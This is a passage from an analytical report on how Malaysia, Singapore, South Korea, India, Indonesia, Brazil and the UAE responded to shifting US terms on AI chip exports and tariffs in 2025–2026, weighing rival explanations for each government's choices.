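Military protection is the most obvious alternative explanation. A government that relies on American forces may accept American terms on AI even when a Chinese offer is better, because it fears damaging its wider relationship with the United States. It may also see Chinese equipment as a danger in itself. The terms of the AI offer would then affect how much the government buys and when, but would rarely change which country it buys from.

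Domestic politics can also override the terms. The political scientist Steven David argued that vulnerable leaders will appease a lesser foreign enemy to deal with a more dangerous enemy, who may be at home. Walt could reply that these leaders are still balancing against their greatest threat. Schweller's *Unanswered Threats* describes how divided governments may instead fail to respond to a danger they can see. A country might remain dependent on one cloud provider because its ministries cannot agree who should pay for a second.

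Companies may choose before their governments do. The United States can press a foreign company directly, and *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* explains when this works better than pressing its government. Suppose many companies use Huawei's network equipment, which is more useful the more of them use it. Each company deciding whether to give it up considers only its own loss, even though leaving makes the equipment less useful to the rest. A government would consider the combined loss and could ask for more in return. Pressing the government works better when the United States has leverage over one industry and wants to change another.

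Large companies can influence the terms as well as respond to them. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, cites the economist Luigi Zingales's argument that market power gives a company the means and the motive to seek political power.

Some governments have too little capacity to bargain. A small ministry without specialist lawyers or engineers may sign the only contract it is offered. The country then looks as if it chose to follow one power, even though its government never compared two offers.

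| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of the AI offer | Countries change suppliers after an offer changes, while their governments and alliances stay the same | They keep the same supplier when a rival's offer becomes clearly better |
| Military protection | Protected countries accept worse terms than others with similar alternatives | A protected country turns to the rival power over AI terms alone |
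| Domestic politics | Policy changes with the government, though the offer does not | Governments of rival parties keep the same policy |
| Companies acting alone | Companies switch before their government decides, or against its wishes | They switch only after an order or subsidy from their government |
| Too little capacity to bargain | Signed contracts match the supplier's first draft | The government wins changes or turns an offer down |

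These tests require comparing what a country did with what it would have done otherwise. *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) takes this standard from the political scientist David Baldwin, who also warned that pressure almost never produces full compliance. A country that gives up half of its Chinese equipment under American pressure may have been influenced a great deal if it had planned to buy more, but very little if the equipment was due for replacement anyway.

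The order of events helps show why a government chose a side, but it can mislead because governments act on terms they expect as well as terms they already have. G42 began removing Chinese hardware almost two years before Washington approved direct chip sales to it. Researchers who looked only at what happened after the approval would miss the effect of expecting it.

The most useful cases are sudden changes that affect many countries at once, for reasons largely unrelated to them. The American order of June 2026 cut off allies, neutral countries and rivals from the same two models. If countries choose sides based on the terms they are offered, those that relied most on American models should have done the most to find alternatives, whether or not they were allies. If they choose based on military protection, allies should have complained but kept buying.

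## What governments did when the terms changed

Two American decisions in 2026 changed the terms for several third-party countries. On 20 February the Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs that Washington had used to obtain trade agreements. On 19 November the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its licence requirement for advanced chips to cover Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

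The court's ruling is the better test of how governments choose, because the judges were not reacting to anything these countries had done. Malaysia declared its trade agreement void, South Korea kept negotiating, Indonesia waited, and India joined Pax Silica on the same day. The November rule is harder to interpret because officials picked the five countries they thought chips were leaking from.

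### Malaysia

Malaysia wants to buy from both the United States and China. Its former trade minister said neutrality included access to chips from both Nvidia and Huawei, according to *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (Wong, Babic and Ilovski, 2026).

In May 2025, six days after the American warning about Huawei's Ascend chips, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced a project with 3,000 units of Ascend hardware. Teo's office withdrew the remarks the next day, and the trade ministry then described the project as a private venture by a Malaysian company, Skyvast. American pressure is the obvious explanation for the reversal, but poor coordination is also plausible, since Teo had announced something that the trade ministry did not regard as government policy.

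Malaysia introduced its permit rule after a clearer threat from Washington, which by July 2025 was preparing to require licences for chips sent to Malaysia and Thailand, according to Fulcrum's *The US-China AI Chip War*. On 14 July Malaysia began requiring a permit to export, tranship or transit high-performance American AI chips. Companies must notify the authorities at least 30 days before a shipment if they know or suspect that someone will misuse the goods.

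The rule covered only chips that left the country. Malaysia required no licence to import them and did not make data centres disclose their final users, as Teoh (2026) reports in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*. People in the industry estimated that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity served the Chinese market. The government could therefore respond to complaints about smuggling without restricting the rental business. Nvidia went further than Malaysian law by requiring its cloud partners to collect some information about customers and limit Chinese business to 49% of their services.

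The United States did not impose the licence requirement for another sixteen months. The permit rule may have helped delay it, but Thailand acted more slowly and avoided the requirement for just as long.

In a trade agreement signed in October 2025, Malaysia promised to align with American export controls in return for a 19% tariff on most of its goods. The agreement also removed tariffs on 1,711 categories of goods, which made up about 12% of Malaysia's exports to the United States, according to Stock's *Malaysia and the United States*. It was unpopular in Malaysia, which never ratified it. Zafrul Aziz, the trade minister when it was signed, acknowledged before leaving office that it was lopsided.

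In March 2026, after the Supreme Court's ruling, Malaysia's new trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the agreement was "null and void", according to The Star's *ART is ‘null and void’, Johari confirms after Supreme Court ruling* (2026). Stock calls Malaysia the first country in the region to formally withdraw from such a deal. But RANE's *Kuala Lumpur Declares Trade Deal Null and Void* (2026) found that neither government had given written notice of termination, so the agreement's legal status was unclear.

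Washington soon found other legal grounds for tariffs. On 24 July it imposed duties of 10% to 12.5% on 60 economies over forced labour, and Malaysia got the lowest rate, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia to continue engagement with US over forced labor tariffs, says PM* (2026). Yusof (2026) notes in *Why Malaysia's 10% US tariff advantage may be short lived* that this rate depended on labour reforms Malaysia had promised. On 25 November the US Trade Representative proposed additional tariffs of up to 18% over excess production.

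After declaring the agreement dead, Johari appealed to it. Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026) reports that Malaysia wants to keep its total tariff at or below the agreed 19%. The Trade Representative also still treats the agreement as relevant, and may raise the proposed tariff to 25% if Malaysia's commitments under it prove unsatisfactory. The final rate is due in the first quarter of 2027, and until then Malaysia has reason to act as if its promise on export controls still holds.

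**The response to the November rule.** Malaysia's position on Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company under American investigation, changed within two weeks:

- On 10 November Johari said the government was not investigating Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, because it had no credible evidence or foreign request.
- On 12 November Johari said Malaysia was considering a law to monitor data centres. Anyone planning to build one would have to disclose its operator, its location and the number of processors, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Johari still saw no legal ground to investigate Speedmatrix.
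- On 13 November the trade ministry said it had not cleared the company and was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported its chips.
- On 18 November Johari told data centres to comply with the new American rule. By then Malaysia was investigating Speedmatrix, as AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reported.
- On 24 November, after Washington had blacklisted Megaspeed and six other companies, Malaysia said it would advise all data-centre operators not to host them, lease space to them or serve them.

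This went beyond what Malaysian law required, since an American blacklist has no direct force there. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, reports that Washington had also wrongly listed PT Megaspeed International, Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary, as being in Malaysia, and that the Malaysian ministry said it was not a company there.

The new terms were already disrupting the financing of Malaysian data centres. Before the rule came out, bankers told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for planned centres had stopped, and that they expected delays of up to six months. Only 55 of the country's 117 approved data-centre projects were operating in November. The American exemption favours operators with a US parent company, so Malaysia may keep many of its data centres but host fewer Chinese customers.

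The chip terms explain much of this behaviour, but tariffs and investment are a strong alternative explanation. The United States bought 13% of Malaysia's exports in 2024. It was also the largest source of approved foreign investment in the first nine months of 2026, at about RM60 billion, compared with RM38 billion from China, according to Mustaffa. Malaysia might have cooperated on chips to protect its exports and this investment even if it had wanted no data centres. Military protection explains less, because Malaysia has no defence treaty with the United States.

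### Singapore

Singapore offers rules and testing that companies from both rival countries can use. AI Verify, a voluntary toolkit the government released in 2022, lets a company test its own AI system and document how it manages risks, under eleven principles such as fairness and transparency. The company receives a report that it can show to customers, but the report does not certify that the system is safe. In 2023 Singapore and the United States published a comparison of AI Verify with the US government's framework for managing AI risks, so that companies could avoid doing the same work twice.

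Tran thinks this kind of check is valuable because AI models are opaque. Much of Southeast Asia's data traffic and cloud computing also passes through Singapore, which gives its standards influence beyond its borders. But Washington's main concern about chips was where servers went after sale, which testing a model for bias does not reveal.

In the year to January 2025, Nvidia billed 18% of its revenue to customers in Singapore but shipped less than 2% of its goods there. Singapore does not automatically enforce other countries' export controls, but it does prosecute companies and people who deceive suppliers. In February 2025 it charged three men with fraud for allegedly giving false information about where servers would end up. The servers, supplied by Dell and Supermicro and worth about US$390 million, went on to Malaysia.

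This approach depends on help from abroad, because the suppliers' records and the servers may be in other countries. Teoh reports that on 12 November 2026 Singapore's authorities said they had "received limited information or assistance" from American counterparts in their 2025 investigation of Megaspeed and other companies. The American account focuses on the two countries' joint inspection of Megaspeed in June 2025. Both can be accurate, because a joint inspection does not require either side to share its evidence.

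Until November 2026, most buyers in Singapore needed no American licence for advanced chips. The country now faces the same requirement as Malaysia, despite having stronger controls. The government has kept cooperating and has defended its record.

The new terms changed Singapore's behaviour less than Malaysia's. As a port and financial centre, Singapore needs foreign companies to trust its courts and customs service, and it was prosecuting server fraud long before the licence requirement. Its close defence relationship with the United States also gives it a reason to cooperate, but this did not protect it from the rule. Singapore's own economic strategy therefore best explains its policy.

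### South Korea

South Korea's chipmakers depend on both China and the United States. Samsung and SK Hynix own large memory plants in China that need American equipment and spare parts. Samsung makes roughly a third of its flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes a similar share of its working memory, or DRAM, in Wuxi.

In October 2022 the United States restricted the sale of advanced chipmaking equipment to plants in China. It gave the two Korean companies a one-year exemption, and in October 2023 it made them "validated end users". That status had no end date and let American suppliers ship approved equipment to the named plants without applying for a licence each time.

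On 29 August 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would revoke this status at the end of the year. It said it intended to license what the plants needed to keep running, but not to license expansion or technology upgrades. South Korea had agreed a trade deal with Washington only a month earlier, and its president had just visited the White House. After further negotiations the companies received annual licences to replace the expired exemptions, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*.

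South Korea had won its companies more time, but not permission to stay indefinitely. Tran compares the exemptions to a financial option, which lets its holder postpone an expensive decision until more is known. Because of them, Samsung did not have to choose in 2022 between abandoning a plant worth billions of dollars and breaking American rules. An annual licence is a much weaker option, because it can keep a production line running but is too short for a company to safely make an investment that takes ten years to pay off.

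South Korea complained and bargained when it lost the exemptions, but it did not loosen its ties with the United States. This gives little support to Tran's suggestion that excessive American pressure might push Seoul towards China, and that this risk should restrain Washington. Part of South Korea's response was to build more at home, through a planned national growth fund of at least 100 trillion won (about US$70 billion) that would help companies such as LG and Naver develop Korean AI models.

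Bloomberg's *World Leaders Scope Out US’s Next Steps After Tariff Ruling* (2026) reported that, after the Supreme Court's ruling, South Korea said the 15% emergency tariff on its goods was void but it would continue talks on implementing its trade agreement. Malaysia, which lost its legal reason to comply at the same time, took the opposite course.

The alliance best explains this difference. About 28,500 American troops are stationed in South Korea to deter the North, so an open break with Washington could weaken the country's defense. But tariffs could also explain it. The United States taxes imported cars under a law that the ruling did not affect, and South Korea's agreement had lowered that tariff from 25% to 15%. Seoul could still lose the lower rate if the agreement collapsed.

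### India

India restricted Chinese technology before advanced AI chips became a diplomatic issue. Twenty Indian soldiers died in a border clash with Chinese troops in June 2020, and two weeks later India banned TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps. It has been less strict about open-weight models. In January 2025 its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said India would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers, which would keep users' data in the country.

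Relations with the United States were also poor in late 2025. Washington had put a 50% tariff on Indian goods, half of it because India bought Russian oil. India was also not among the founding signatories of Pax Silica that December. In early February 2026 the two governments announced a deal that cut the tariff to 18% and promised more trade in processors for data centres. On 20 February, at the AI summit it hosted in New Delhi, India signed the Pax Silica declaration.

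It is hard to identify anything India gained by joining Pax Silica that it could not have had otherwise. Since 2018 India has been in the favourable export category that the UAE joined only in July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule restored licence requirements for three groups of countries and added five other countries. India is in neither set. Singapore is one of the five even though it is a founding member of Pax Silica, so membership alone can't explain India's better treatment.

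India has kept some influence over the language of AI diplomacy since it hosted the G20, and both the United States and China endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration. Its national AI programme already offers start-ups and researchers subsidised use of about 38,000 processors, though a single data centre planned in Indonesia would have more than four times as many.

The sequence of events suggests that the border conflict best explains why India keeps Chinese companies out of sensitive technology, and that better trade terms help explain why it joined Pax Silica in February instead of December. Domestic politics is a rival explanation for both, because Indian voters were angry about the border deaths and Indian companies gained from the removal of Chinese competitors.

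### Indonesia and Brazil

Indonesia finalised a trade agreement with the United States on 19 February 2026, accepting a 19% tariff. The US Supreme Court ruled the next day. Bloomberg reported that the Indonesian government said only that it was monitoring the decision and the US government's next steps. Indonesia had joined the BRICS group, which includes China and Russia, in January 2025 and stayed out of Pax Silica, so it was not simply following the United States.

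Indonesia's largest AI project is a 360-megawatt campus on the island of Batam, near Singapore. Wong and colleagues report that it should start running 170,000 Nvidia processors in the first quarter of 2027. If each is as powerful as a B200, together they would equal about 425,000 H100s, more than two and a half times the likely capacity of the first two buildings near Abu Dhabi. Indonesia supplies the land and power, the Australian company Firmus will operate the campus, and the Singaporean company DayOne is helping to develop it.

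None of this capacity is running yet. Neither Firmus nor DayOne appears to qualify for the November rule's exemption for American companies, so the chips will need licences. DayOne's business with Chinese customers may make approval harder.

Indonesia's policy is consistent with hedging, but limited capacity could explain it nearly as well. Foreign companies brought the chips, the customers and most of the expertise. A government that depends on them for all three may keep its options open because it has no detailed AI policy.

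The evidence is too thin to assign Brazil a motive, because by 5 December the rule had been in force for only sixteen days. Brazil does have a large Chinese project in prospect. In December 2025 TikTok, which ByteDance owns outside the United States, announced that it would invest more than 200 billion reais (about US$37 billion) in a data centre in the state of Ceará. The rule's exemption for recommender systems might cover part of TikTok's work there, but the general requirement for chips sent to Brazil would still apply. Brazil's choice will become clearer if it tightens its export checks, seeks a deal like Qatar's or turns to Chinese hardware.

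### Shared compute and middle-power coalitions

Governments can also respond to worse terms together. Europe already has shared machines, while most proposals elsewhere are still on paper.

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, which the EU and its members created in 2018, buys supercomputers with pooled money. The EU paid half the cost of one of them, LUMI in Finland, and a group of European countries paid the rest. LUMI has been running since 2022, and each side receives computing time in proportion to its contribution, so Estonian researchers can use a machine their government could not have bought.

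A newer shared machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia processors, each roughly as powerful as an H100. That was about 0.1% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Each of Europe's planned gigafactories would have around four times as many processors. LUMI and JUPITER both use American chips, so Europe's pooled purchases are still subject to American export law.

Sharing a computing cluster works best when countries need it at different times. If five governments each need 10,000 chips for two months of training a year, one cluster of 10,000 chips can serve them all in ten months. The saving largely disappears for public services that run every day. It would also disappear in a crisis that cut off foreign cloud services, because all five would want the cluster at once.

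Countries that buy chips together may get a lower price or earlier delivery, but export licences could be harder to get. If one partner has lax controls, the US government could refuse chips to a cluster that all of them use.

SEA-LION, a family of AI language models, serves several Southeast Asian countries, and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has a voluntary guide to AI governance, but the region has nothing comparable to Europe's joint supercomputers. ASEAN members compete for the same data centres, and only Singapore and the Philippines had signed Pax Silica by September 2026. Protesters marched against the initiative in Manila that August.

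Fulcrum calls for regional coordination on export controls. Without it, brokers can avoid close inspections in Malaysia by shipping through a neighbour that inspects less closely. In May 2026 American authorities alleged that a Bangkok company had helped divert servers worth billions of dollars to China. A shared register of company owners would help officials trace ownership through firms in Hong Kong or the Cayman Islands to Chinese parent companies.

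According to Fulcrum, many governments in the region lack the capacity for this work, not the will. Malaysia's record suggests that both matter. Tracing owners is difficult, but within a week the government went from seeing no grounds for an investigation to carrying one out, and officials are unlikely to have acquired new skills in that time. The task was also not entirely new, since the American requirement covering foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies dated from November 2023, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

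The leading powers are building their own coalitions, which makes independent ones harder to form. In January 2026 Jacob Helberg, the American official behind the Pax Silica coalition, said its members would face no "purity test" over their dealings with China. In July China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai with 29 founding members. Wong and colleagues cite a Reuters report on a draft American letter that was stricter about belonging to both groups. The State Department declined to comment, and it is unclear whether Washington will send the letter.

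Liu proposes small coalitions of countries that supply different parts of one technology. In photonics, which uses light to move data between chips, Soitec in France makes base materials, Tower in Israel makes wafers, and Sivers in Sweden and Lumentum in the United States make lasers and other parts. Countries in such a chain could bargain as a group because a buyer needs all the parts.

The example also shows a limit, since one of the four companies is American and the others may use American technology. Middle powers can also restrict supplies to each other, as Japan did in 2019 when it limited exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea during a dispute over wartime labour. South Korea began to develop its own supplies. A coalition would need rules to stop its members from exploiting their dependence on each other in this way. Liu has not yet tested the idea on a working group.

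### The cases beside the UAE's

The UAE accepted stricter terms than any country above and got more chips in return. G42 gave up its Chinese holdings, but public bodies kept working with Chinese partners and the country kept its extensive Huawei 5G network, according to New Lines Institute.

| Country | Terms before, and what changed | Response | Result by December 2026 | Best explanation, and main rival |
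|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Scarce chip licences; then an offer of chips in return for cutting Chinese ties | G42 dropped Chinese suppliers and shareholdings | Licence-free chips for G42 until April 2027 | Terms; rival: security ties, especially during the war with Iran |
| Malaysia | Chips without a country-wide licence; then tariff threats and the November rule | Export permits, a trade agreement it later called void, and action against blacklisted companies | Licences for most buyers and an unsettled tariff | Terms, including tariffs; rival: domestic politics, which helped to sink the agreement |
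| Singapore | Founding member of Pax Silica; then the November rule | Continued prosecutions and cooperation | Licences for most buyers | Domestic economic strategy; rival: security ties |
| South Korea | Open-ended exemptions for plants in China; then their removal | Negotiation, and investment at home | Annual licences | Security ties; rival: terms, especially car tariffs |
| India | High tariffs and no place in Pax Silica; then a trade deal | Joined Pax Silica, still limiting Chinese companies | No country-wide licence for chips | Security for excluding Chinese companies, terms for the timing; rival: domestic politics |
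| Indonesia | A new trade deal; then the court ruling and the November rule | Waited, and stayed out of Pax Silica | A very large campus planned, its chips subject to licences | Domestic priorities, with low confidence; rival: too little capacity to bargain |
| Brazil | No country-wide licence; then the November rule | Too early to tell | Licences for most buyers | Not enough evidence |

These judgements are tentative. The table covers seven countries that attracted attention because something happened to them, and leaves out the many governments that did nothing when their terms changed. The causes also overlap. South Korea's alliance affects the terms it receives, and Malaysia's trade with the United States affects its domestic politics. Washington was also responding to these countries, since Chinese demand for Malaysian data centres helped bring about the November rule.

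A few cases can't show how often terms decide a country's choice, but they can disprove claims that something always works. For example, South Korea had a treaty alliance and still lost an exemption that had no end date.
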